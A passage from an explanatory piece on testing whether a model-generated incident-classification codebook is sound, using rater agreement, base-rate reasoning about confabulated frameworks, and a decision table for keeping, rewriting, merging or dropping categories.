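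The pass mark can matter even more. Seven of the eight human-made software taxonomies missed Krippendorff's lower limit for alpha. If those taxonomies were all sound and their failure rate of 87.5% were typical, failing by this standard would be weak evidence that a framework was confabulated. Even if every confabulated framework failed, a failure would raise the probability of confabulation only from 0.50 to 0.53.

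The software and interview studies of model-made frameworks don't show the real failure rates, because they included no frameworks known to be empty. Researchers could estimate the rate for confabulated frameworks by building many from scrambled cases and testing them. For sound frameworks, they could stage incidents with known causes, have a model write a codebook that describes those causes, and record how often raters fail to apply it. Until someone measures both rates with similar cases and raters, a precise probability would be misleading.

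### Keeping, rewriting, merging or dropping the categories

The company can still make a reasonable decision by combining the score with the other results:

| Results | Decision |
|---|---|
| Raters agree, they follow the definitions, and the categories predict the outcome chosen in advance | Keep the framework for that purpose |
| Raters agree, but the categories don't predict the outcome | Don't use the framework for that purpose |
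| Raters disagree, but better wording or fuller reports fix most of the problem | Rewrite the codebook or the report form, then test again on new reports |
| Raters still confuse two categories after the repairs, and both need the same response | Merge the two categories, then test again on new reports |
| Raters still confuse two categories after the repairs, but the most common answers predict different responses | Keep the distinction for overall trends, don't rely on it for single reports, and keep working on the rules |
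| Raters disagree across most categories after the repairs, and the framework does no better than empty ones at either agreement or prediction | Drop the framework |

Before dropping the framework, the company should have raters apply the manager's four causes to the same reports. If those work much better, it can switch to them. If they fail too, new categories may not help, and the company should first improve what employees record about each incident.
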